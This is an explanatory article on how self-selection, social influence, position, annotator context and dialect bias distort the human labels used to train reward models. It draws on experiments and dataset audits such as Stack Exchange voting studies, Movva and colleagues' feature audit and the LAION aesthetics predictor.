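The harm from response propensity and hidden context depends on how much they vary among real users. Researchers have measured this by asking everyone to rate a product instead of waiting for volunteers, casting votes at random, and rearranging search results. They did not train reward models on the data, but their experiments show what kind of error a reward model would learn from each type of label.

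### Who writes a review

In 2005, four- and five-star ratings made up 78% of Amazon's book ratings and over 70% of its DVD and video ratings. There were some one-star ratings and very few in between, so a bar chart of the stars looks like a letter J. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution*, trace this shape to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so many who would rate a product badly never buy it. Customers with strong feelings about a product are also more likely to review it than those who thought it was all right. Products with middling averages had J-shaped ratings too, so high product quality alone can't explain the shape.

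The three researchers had every participant in an experiment review the same music CD, to see what ratings look like when people don't choose whether to review. The ratings formed a single hump, with 3% of participants giving five stars and 7% giving one. Amazon's ratings for the same CD were J-shaped and had a significantly higher average. The experiment removed both kinds of self-selection at once, so it can't show which matters more. It also tested only one CD, which is a small basis for a general claim.

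A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle.

| Buyer's opinion | Buyers | Share who write a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 stars | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| 3 stars | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 4 stars | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 5 stars | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The buyers' average opinion is 3.25 stars, but the average review gives 3.92. The largest group of buyers wrote only 4 of the 75 reviews. If a reward model were trained to predict stars from these texts, its training data would contain ten times as many five-star reviews as three-star ones, so it would learn a lot about how people express delight but very little about how they describe something adequate.

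The pattern also appears outside Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings on most of them cluster at the extremes. The clustering varied with how selective a platform's customers were about which purchases they reviewed. A developer who pools star ratings from several platforms therefore also pools different reviewing habits. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, the number of reviews seems to reflect consumers' preferences better than the ratings do.

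Companies can reduce the problem by asking customers for reviews. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that these invitations made reviews less extreme and more representative. That helps with future ratings, but for an old dataset the developer would have to estimate who stayed silent, which propensity weighting tries to do.

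### One arbitrary vote

Forum voters, like reviewers, choose whether to take part, but they can usually also see earlier votes. A comment may therefore have a high score because it is good or because people followed the earlier votes. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated these explanations with an experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site, as MIT News reported. They randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and its final score was 25% higher on average.

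The down-votes had no such lasting effect. They led some people to add more down-votes and others to correct them, and the two responses cancelled out.

The extra up-votes could have come from different people voting or from people changing their minds. If an up-vote only attracted more people who were already inclined to like the comment, each vote would still be an honest opinion. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that he and his co-authors found little evidence of this. They found that the same groups of users gave a larger proportion of up-votes, so at least some people's judgements had changed.

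Suppose two equally good comments would each have ended with 8 votes, but an arbitrary early vote lifts one to 10. A developer who pairs comments by their votes will mark that one as chosen. The timestamp rule prevents this only if the comment that got the early vote is the older one.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, with partly different results. Every two minutes a program picked a new post and, after a random delay of up to an hour, gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. A second program did the same with comments. Four days later the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

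| Random vote | News-site comments (Muchnik and co-authors) | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +25% | +11% | No significant change in the average |
| Down | No lasting change | −5% | −37% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the news site listed comments by time, while Reddit ranks them by votes. A down-vote on Reddit can move a comment down the page or, in a long thread, out of the 200 comments that readers see by default. Glenski and Weninger also sampled comments from posts that were already rising, where another up-vote may not have added much visibility.

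The Reddit comment results need some caution. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of each treatment, but the data contain 35,704 comments with up-votes, 31,830 with down-votes and 28,952 with neither. Chance would almost never produce this split, so either the program did not assign votes equally or comments dropped out of some groups more than others. The groups of posts were close to equal in size.

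Glenski and Weninger also report that most posts ended with a score of 2 or less and that most comments never received a vote. When totals are this low, one vote can easily decide which of two comments is labeled the better answer in a training pair.

### First on the page

A comment's place on the page can affect its votes even if nobody looks at the score. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) showed paid workers questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners and asked them to pick the most correct of two or eight answers. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw a score beside each answer, with the highest at the top. They believed the score counted earlier choices, but the researchers had generated it at random.

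The second group picked one of the top four out of eight answers 68% of the time. They would have done so 50% of the time if they had judged only the answers. Showing scores strengthened the preference for the top of the list, but at any given position the size of the score made almost no difference. The workers may have read the list as a ranking without paying much attention to the numbers.

The preference also depended on how much there was to read. With two answers and no scores, workers slightly favoured the second. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found a similar pattern in real votes, using five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange sites. As the number of answers grew, voters relied more on an answer's position and on its share of all the words on the page. An answer's length is available to a reward model, though its position isn't, so the model could learn to score long answers highly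 because tired readers voted for them.

A change to Stack Exchange's software provides a check on whether results from paid workers choosing one answer also hold for volunteers voting. Until August 2009 the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 votes on its programming site, Stack Overflow, from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. They estimate that a slightly higher place can raise an answer's chance of getting a vote by up to 30%, compared with random order.

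Author reputation is harder to study, because well-known authors may write better answers. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) used instrumental variables on Stack Exchange logs. An instrument for badges, for example, is something that changes an author's number of badges but can affect the votes on an answer only through those badges. Compared with this method, ordinary regression underestimated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, as one would expect, since a good answer tends to get good votes both early and late. The estimates rely on the assumption that the instruments have no other route to the votes, which no data can prove.

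Both Stack Exchange analyses found that early votes matter less than the news-site experiment might suggest, possibly because of the subject matter. Muchnik and his co-authors found that an up-vote led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about IT or economics. It seems plausible that people rely less on other people's votes when they can test a piece of code themselves. If so, votes from a programming forum and a political forum contain different errors, and the same correction wouldn't suit both.

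People vote rather differently when all these influences are removed. Dev and colleagues describe a game called GuessTheKarma, in which players chose between two images from Reddit without seeing their scores or rank. Reddit's scores did not predict the players' choices very well.

### Early comments

People who post first tend to benefit from both position and early votes. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied 3.16 million comments on 96,123 posts in Reddit's mental-health forums. They had GPT-4 rate each comment from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and practical advice, and averaged the ratings. Comments from the first half-hour rated lower than those from the next half-hour, yet earlier comments tended to get more votes.

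Early comments have more time to collect votes. To account for this, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and voted at random among the comments already posted. Early comments had a smaller advantage in the simulation than in the real data. Ye and colleagues suspect that early comments also gain from being near the top.

Votes had almost no relation to the quality ratings. The correlation between a comment's rank by votes and its rating was 0.08 in the expected direction, and the top-voted comment averaged 5.63, about the same as a typical comment. If GPT-4's ratings had set the order, the top comment would have averaged 7.83, but this comparison is biased in GPT-4's favor because the highest of many ratings is bound to be high. The ratings are also a questionable standard, since a blunt reply telling someone that their dose is dangerous and they should call a doctor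 might deserve its votes despite scoring badly on empathy and encouragement.

*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) reports that later comments tended to score higher in four Reddit communities, including r/AskReddit and r/science, while earlier comments tended to score higher in the others it studied. This complicates the timestamp rule in Stanford Human Preferences, which keeps a pair of comments only if the winner was not posted first. The rule removes pairs in which timing may have helped the winner when early comments have the advantage, but when late comments have it, the rule keeps those pairs and discards the ones in which an early comment won despite its timing.

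A safer approach is to compare only items that appeared at nearly the same time, as *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) does with Reddit posts. This works whether earlier or later items have the advantage, but it leaves fewer pairs.

### Clicks and skipped results

Click logs, like vote totals, don't show what else the person read, but eye tracking can. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked students to answer ten questions using Google and recorded where they looked. They got usable eye data from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second. Separate judges saw the search results in shuffled order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

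The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first much more. To test whether this was because Google had put the better result first, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students in the second phase. The table shows the number of searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
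|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Across both conditions, the more relevant result got 34 of 36 clicks when it was first and 9 of 24 when it was second. If relevance alone had determined the clicks, its share would have been the same in both positions. Joachims and colleagues call this effect of position trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google's judgement over their own.

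Trust may be only part of the explanation. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had first looked at the second one only 57% of the time. Some may have stopped reading because the first result seemed good enough, which has more to do with saving effort than with trusting Google. Either way, a model trained to predict clicks would score a result higher for having been at the top.

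Other students saw Google's results in reverse order. They read further down the page and clicked less often, so people do respond to relevance. But the results they clicked were less relevant on average than the ones students clicked in the normal order, because they were choosing from a worse selection near the top. A click therefore means that the person judged a result better than the others they saw, and those depend on the search engine.

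Joachims and colleagues recommend comparing a clicked result with the ones the user skipped. Suppose someone sees five results and clicks the first, third and fifth. People mostly read downwards, so this person probably saw and skipped the second result before clicking the third. Under this method, the third result counts as better than the second, and the fifth counts as better than both the second and the fourth. The click on the first result gives no comparison, because the person hadn't skipped anything to get there.

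In the first phase, these inferred preferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Agreement was similar when the top two results were swapped (80%) and when the whole list was reversed (83%). Another method, which assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first phase but only 70% on the reversed lists. Its higher agreement in the first phase was partly due to Google's ranking, since the method would have reached 62% even if people had always clicked the first result without considering it.

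The skipping method also worked when the judges assessed whole pages instead of the short previews, although agreement was slightly lower, at 78%. A longer version of the study, Joachims (2007), found that such preferences are also reasonably accurate when someone rewords the same question over several searches.

In every pair this method produces, the winner is the result that was lower on the page. A reward model that reversed Google's order would fit those pairs perfectly, so the developer needs other evidence in favour of results that were already at the top. The method is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who sees a single reply hasn't skipped anything.

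### Describing a comment and condemning it

Moderation labels raise a different problem, because the question annotators answer may only resemble the developer's. Many toxicity datasets record whether a comment contains an insult or obscene language, and a developer might mistake these labels for judgments about whether the comment breaks a rule.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with four invented rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and forum comments. Each rule banned three features. One group of annotators said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if any feature was. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

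The first method found more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should give the same answer. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are accusing someone. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

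The evidence that the two methods produce different labels is weaker for forum comments, the case closest to moderation. Only 3.5% of individual comments got significantly different labels, and up to 5% would be expected to by chance even if the methods were identical. The evidence for a difference comes from a small average shift across all 2,000 comments.

Even so, when Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on people's judgements of violations, those trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to flag violations that people did not. On the comments, switching to labels of actual violations improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. A reward model trained on descriptive toxicity labels would probably also be too harsh, penalising a reply for a swear word that no moderator would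 remove.

### Dialect and the annotator

Annotators also disagree about what counts as offensive, and they disagree more about some people's writing than others'. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic, although speakers of African American English use the second sentence without hostility.

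Sap and colleagues examined two sets of labelled tweets, using software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. So besides copying the annotators' decisions, this classifier had learned to treat the dialect as a sign that a tweet was offensive.

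The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets in one dialect might have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they asked three groups of workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone and whether it offended them. One group saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

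| What the workers were told | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The text was the same in every row, so the difference comes from what the workers knew about its author, which makes this a fairly pure case of hidden context. The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other reductions were. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct.

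Other work suggests that the problem is widespread. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all five. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to a review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In a case study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to those annotators' ratings than to other annotators' ratings. A developer who uses such scores as a reward in detoxification training therefore adopts some annotators' attitudes without choosing them.

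### Why people report things

Readers choose whether to press a report button, and may do so because of a threat, a tasteless joke or a dislike of the author's politics. The toxicity experiments can't separate these motives, because the researchers chose the items and paid annotators to label all of them. There is much less direct evidence on why people flag than on why they vote or click.

Coordinated flagging could distort the labels badly because so few readers report anything. Suppose 10,000 people read a post and one in every 1,000 reports it, giving 10 reports. If 30 people in a chat group agree to report it too, the total rises to 40, although the group makes up only 0.3% of the readers. A model trained on the number of reports would treat the post as four times as objectionable. If the group reports many posts that express the same political view, the model can learn to associate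 that view's vocabulary with breaking the rules.

The Reddit experiment comes closest to testing hostile labelling, since Glenski and Weninger designed it partly to study malicious votes. It suggests that a single hostile vote can do lasting damage where votes control visibility. This may not carry over to reports, which usually go to a moderator instead of appearing publicly, so other users can't follow or correct them. A moderator's decision to remove a post is probably a better label than the reports themselves, unless the moderator simply acts on the number of reports.

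### Which errors more data would remove

With enough voters, unrelated mistakes such as pressing the wrong arrow cancel out, but an influence that pushes voters in the same direction doesn't. In the experiment with random scores, 68% of choices went to the top half of a list of eight answers. Chance would typically move that figure by about 9 percentage points with 25 choices and by about half a point with 10,000. The larger sample would give the developer a more precise figure, but it still wouldn't measure the quality of the answers.

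A reward model averages over many texts, so a shared influence on voters causes a lasting error in the reward when it correlates with something visible in the text. Muchnik and his co-authors gave comments up-votes at random. Those votes made individual scores misleading, but over many thousands of comments a reward model would find no wording that predicted them. Real early votes, by contrast, may go to quick, short replies or to well-known authors with a recognisable style, and a model can learn to reward both brevity and that style.

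This makes it risky to describe a biased label as merely noisy. Balagopalan and colleagues found that using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as making 20% to 40% of the labels random, but that comparison holds only for one dataset size. Collecting more labels would gradually reduce the harm from the random ones, but annotators answering the descriptive question would still find too many violations. Dialect is an even harder case because a tweet's wording reveals it almost completely. More tweets labelled by the same annotators would only help a model recognise the dialect more reliably and penalise it.

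## Audits of the values in existing label sets

Experiments with random votes or reordered search results have to run while people are still voting or clicking. A developer who downloads years of old forum votes has only the texts and the vote totals, but can still audit them by searching for features of a text, such as jokes, bullet points or a refusal, that tend to go with a better label. Other audits compare a finished model's scores on chosen inputs.

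### How an audit finds what predicts a label

The simplest audit tests a guess about what people prefer. A researcher who suspects that people like long answers can compare the word counts of preferred and rejected answers, but this method finds only preferences that someone thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the features from the data instead. It audits seven datasets, including Reddit votes from Stanford Human Preferences, votes from LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) and several sets of purpose-collected comparisons.

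The method compares pairs of replies to the same prompt. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. It has 32 features in total and uses about four for a typical pair, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference. A feature's value is positive when reply A has more of it and negative when reply B does.

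These features have no names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs of replies with large values for a feature and writes a short phrase to describe it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model, given only the phrase, then judges which reply fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. The correlation averaged 0.33 across the datasets, so the phrases describe the features only roughly.

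The last step is a regression that predicts which reply the person chose:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ is the feature's effect after accounting for length. Without $\ell$, a preference for long replies would look like a preference for anything long replies tend to contain, such as headings. Movva and colleagues report the result as a difference in win rate, which is a reply's chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when the other reply does. They shuffled the order of the replies, so a difference of +10 points means the reply with more of the feature wins about 55 times in 100.

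A difference like this is a correlation. Suppose a forum's well-known regulars write informally, and readers vote for them because they recognise the names. In 1,000 pairs of an informal and a formal comment, a regular wrote the informal one in 300 pairs and the formal one in 100, and the regular's comment wins 80% of the time. In the other 600, readers recognise neither author and each comment wins half the time. The informal comment wins 560 of the 1,000 pairs, so the audit would report +12 points for informality, although nobody voted on tone. Controlling for length wouldn't help, and the audit can't control for fame because the dataset doesn't record which authors are well known.

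Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have caused people's votes, but point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a reward model will learn than of why people voted as they did.

### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps don't use the labels. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the ways replies in a dataset differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences that predict the label. If both replies in every pair are equally polite, no number of votes can show whether people like politeness.

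How the replies in a dataset differ depends largely on how the developers obtained them. Participants in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, the developers asked a single model for four replies with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

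None of the 25 features that Movva and colleagues describe for Reddit is about refusing a request, presumably because people who don't want to answer a post don't comment. A reward model trained only on Reddit votes would have almost no examples from which to learn when a chatbot should refuse.

### Forum readers, arena visitors and instructed annotators

The audit left out questions with correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Correctness might dominate people's choices on those questions, and embeddings probably don't capture it. The results show what people favour when there is no agreed answer, but not how strongly voters favour correct answers. For Reddit, the researchers also kept only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 votes and at least twice as many as the loser. Most Reddit comments get far fewer than 10.

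| Label set | Feature of the reply | Difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit votes | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit votes | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| LMArena votes | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
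| PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

These rows aren't strictly comparable because each dataset has its own features. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model mark the same 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a reply's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena and lowered them in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt a reply more than any other feature in PRISM. Reddit voters favoured replies that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

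The Reddit effects in the table are modest. A difference of +7 means the more informal comment wins 53 or 54 times in 100. Some of the descriptions also appear to conflict. The full Reddit list gives +31 to concise, direct advice without extra elaboration and +29 to long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes, even though the regression controls for length. It also gives +7 to general advice *without* personal anecdotes. Several of these features may mainly separate substantial answers from throwaway comments, and the phrases may describe them badly. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading the examples behind it.

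Movva and colleagues examined refusals on LMArena. In the pairs with the largest values for refusal, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. Replies that avoided sexual content also did 14 points worse, and this effect was unchanged when the researchers dropped every pair that contained an explicit refusal. LMArena votes and HH-RLHF labels therefore favor roughly opposite responses to harmful requests, and a developer who mixes them may get a reward model that follows neither consistently. Movva and colleagues also found that reversing some of the LMArena labels made a reward model's choices safer.

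One way to judge how much of the labels these features explain is to compare their predictions with those of an ordinary reward model, using AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features cover most of what the model learned. On Reddit they scored 0.717 and the reward model 0.833, so about a third of the model's advantage over guessing came from something the audit didn't identify. An auditor who found nothing alarming among the Reddit features would therefore have left much of what the model learned unexamined.

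### Which forum the votes came from

The audit's Reddit figures also average over many forums. An informal answer that does well on a forum for jokes might do badly on r/AskHistorians, where readers expect detailed answers with sources. Kumar, Park and colleagues (*COMPO*, 2024) studied such differences using more than a million pairs of comments from 187 forums, which they grouped into science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They used the same timestamp rule as Stanford Human Preferences and required the winner to have at least twice the loser's votes.

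They trained reward models with and without the forum's name in the input and measured how often each model gave the winning comment the higher score.

| Subject | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The forum's name helps most where one would expect communities to disagree or to have different rules about what makes a good answer. But the gains are small, considering the premise that liberal and conservative forums would vote very differently on the same comments. One explanation is that most of what a model can predict from votes is common to all the forums. Another, which Kumar and colleagues suggest for the forums where the name didn't help, is that it is redundant. A question about gun rights, for example,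 may already reveal which side's forum it comes from. The accuracies aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the same pair of comments rarely appears on two forums.

The forum's name had a clearer effect when the researchers trained language models to write answers. Human annotators preferred answers from models given the right forum name, and those answers also scored higher on automated measures. The wrong name made answers worse. The forum is hidden context in the sense used earlier, but a developer can easily reveal it because every Reddit post records it. The developer must then choose which community a chatbot should imitate when its user hasn't named one.

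### Sentiment labels and the systems built on them

A sentiment label made from review stars depends on both the customer's rating and the developer's conversion rule. A developer might count one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and drop three-star reviews as unclear. In the earlier kettle example, this rule gives 55 positive and 16 negative labels and removes the few reviews from buyers who thought the kettle was all right.

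A classifier trained on the remaining labels can learn which words people use about disappointing products. If "refund" appears mostly in one-star reviews, the classifier may give a low score to a polite, correct explanation of how to get a refund. Using that score as a reward would discourage a customer-service chatbot from mentioning refunds.

People's names and genders can affect sentiment scores too. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 entries to a competition on predicting emotion in tweets. They wrote 8,640 short sentences from 11 templates and varied one word at a time, so that "my daughter" became "my son", or a first name common among African Americans replaced one common among European Americans. Any difference in score must therefore come from that word. Unlike Movva and colleagues' method, this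 is a causal test of the system, but it provides no direct evidence about the people who labelled the training data.

For overall sentiment, 29 of the 36 systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names, and four gave higher scores to sentences with African American names. Twenty-two systems scored the female versions of sentences higher, and nine scored the male versions higher. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.01 for race, but one system's score changed by 0.34 when a single gendered word changed.

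The effect on a policy would depend on the size of the gap. Suppose a developer uses such a score as the reward, with the usual penalty at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and two versions of a story differ only in a character's name and start out equally likely. The best policy would choose the favoured version 52.5% of the time if the gap were 0.01 and 97% of the time if it were 0.34.

The labels may explain some of the gender difference, but the common racial difference probably came from elsewhere. Most of the systems also used word lists or models trained on other text, which could carry their own biases. To isolate the labels' effect, Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined a simple baseline that learned only from the words in the labelled tweets. Its gender difference leaned the same way as in most of the systems. Its race differences were tiny, below 0.002, and ran the other way, with slightly higher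 sentiment for African American names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad caution that a learning method can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in its data, so the baseline doesn't settle the matter. These labels also came from people who annotated tweets, and a classifier trained on review stars could have quite different biases.

### Whose taste an image score records

Photography-contest votes are the largest source of training data for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive an image is. LAION, a non-profit that makes open datasets, used the predictor to select training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers have since used the predictor's scores to evaluate generated images and as a reward when training image generators.

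Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the scores came from.

| Source | Share of training images | Who rated them | Typical number of ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photography-contest website, 2002–2012 | 60% | The site's members | 201 |
| AI-generated images | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Images containing logos and text | 6% | 18 volunteers | 1 |

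The contest's voters judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, so their votes are comparable within a theme but not between themes. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor's only input is the image, so it may score a good frightening picture as mediocre. Averaging the votes also hides disagreement, which tended to be greatest over unconventional photographs. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said in a video that he chose how to combine the three sources partly by his own taste.

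Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. It gave 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, a score of at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. One of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 2,782 abstract expressionist works reached that threshold. Most of the training images are photographs, which could plausibly explain why realistic works score higher, but nobody has retrained the predictor without them to check.

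Taylor and colleagues also see an "imperial gaze" in the scores. Among 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These were mainly Western paintings and photographs and Japanese prints, and none came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. The evidence for a cultural preference is weaker than the evidence for a preference for realism, because the collections also contain different kinds of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had one high-scoring image out of 37,709, compared with 35 out of 2,289 for European paintings. A predictor that gave low scores to photographs of objects from any culture would also score most of the Egyptian collection low. Comparing the same kind of object across cultures, such as paintings or pots, would be a fairer test.

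In LAION's collection, images whose captions mention women are over-represented among the high-scoring images, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ people are under-represented. This correlation could partly reflect which photographs professionals take and how they caption them. An image generator trained to raise the score could still learn to draw more women, just as a chatbot could learn slang from Reddit votes.

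### Opinions in finished reward models

Opinion polls provide the most direct test of whose views a reward model reproduces. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages using the earlier formula for a choice among several options, with $\beta$ set to 1, and measured how close the results were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

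Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included people from the South, people with incomes below $30,000 and people with a high-school education. Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and people who called themselves very liberal were among the worst matched.

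A reward model with no opinions could produce a similar ranking, so the ranking doesn't show that reward models share the opinions of poorer Southerners. If a model scores two answers equally, the formula gives 50% to each. A group that splits 55–45 then has an alignment of 0.95 on Elle's measure, while a group that splits 90–10 gets 0.60. Groups whose members mostly agree with one another would score low whatever they believed. The very conservative also ranked near the bottom, which fits this explanation better than a political one.

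Some of the models seem to have guessed on a related test. Elle had them choose among a stereotyped continuation of a sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype and an unrelated one. One model chose each about a third of the time. Another, UltraRM, leaned toward the stereotype, choosing it 46% of the time and its opposite 35% of the time. Instructing the models to answer as a member of a particular group rarely brought their answers closer to that group's.

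Elle doesn't trace any of this to particular labels. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on a lot of opinionated text, so a leaning could predate the preference data. Separating the two sources would require scoring the same questions before and after training on the labels. Elle also ran the models in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether these are values

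"Values" suggests views about what is good or right that a person would defend if asked. Few of the audited features clearly fit that description. A liking for headings and bold type is a matter of taste or convenience, and people differ in their formatting preferences. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although annotators as a whole clearly favored lists.

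The votes against refusals on LMArena, which look more like a moral position, come from the people who wrote the prompts. Somebody who has just asked for an explicit story will probably be annoyed by a refusal, and somebody who thinks chatbots shouldn't write such stories is unlikely to ask for one. The votes therefore show that people who make these requests want them fulfilled, but not that LMArena's visitors in general, let alone the public, think a chatbot should fulfil them.

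In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so widespread hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing reply recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. The developers had asked the model for replies with diverse values, and it had apparently produced some by adding a cause to an ordinary answer.

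Values may still have contributed, since this effect varied in strength with the annotators' politics. But the average mostly reflects people's dislike of irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on the same labels could learn a simpler rule and give lower scores to any reply that discusses the environment, even when the user asked how to reduce their emissions.

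## How well reward models trained on forum votes predict other judgements

A reward model trained on forum votes can predict other votes from the same forum fairly well. Developers also need it to predict which of two replies people will choose when they deliberately compare them. Researchers have tested this with chatbot replies, casual conversation and short stories, and the models usually predict these choices less accurately than they predict votes.

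### Votes as a first stage of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used votes in a first stage of training, which they called preference-model pretraining. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they trained ordinary language models on millions of pairs of texts from public websites, then fine-tuned them on a small set of comparisons from the target task. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs and Reddit 1.1 million. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the repaired passage as the better text.

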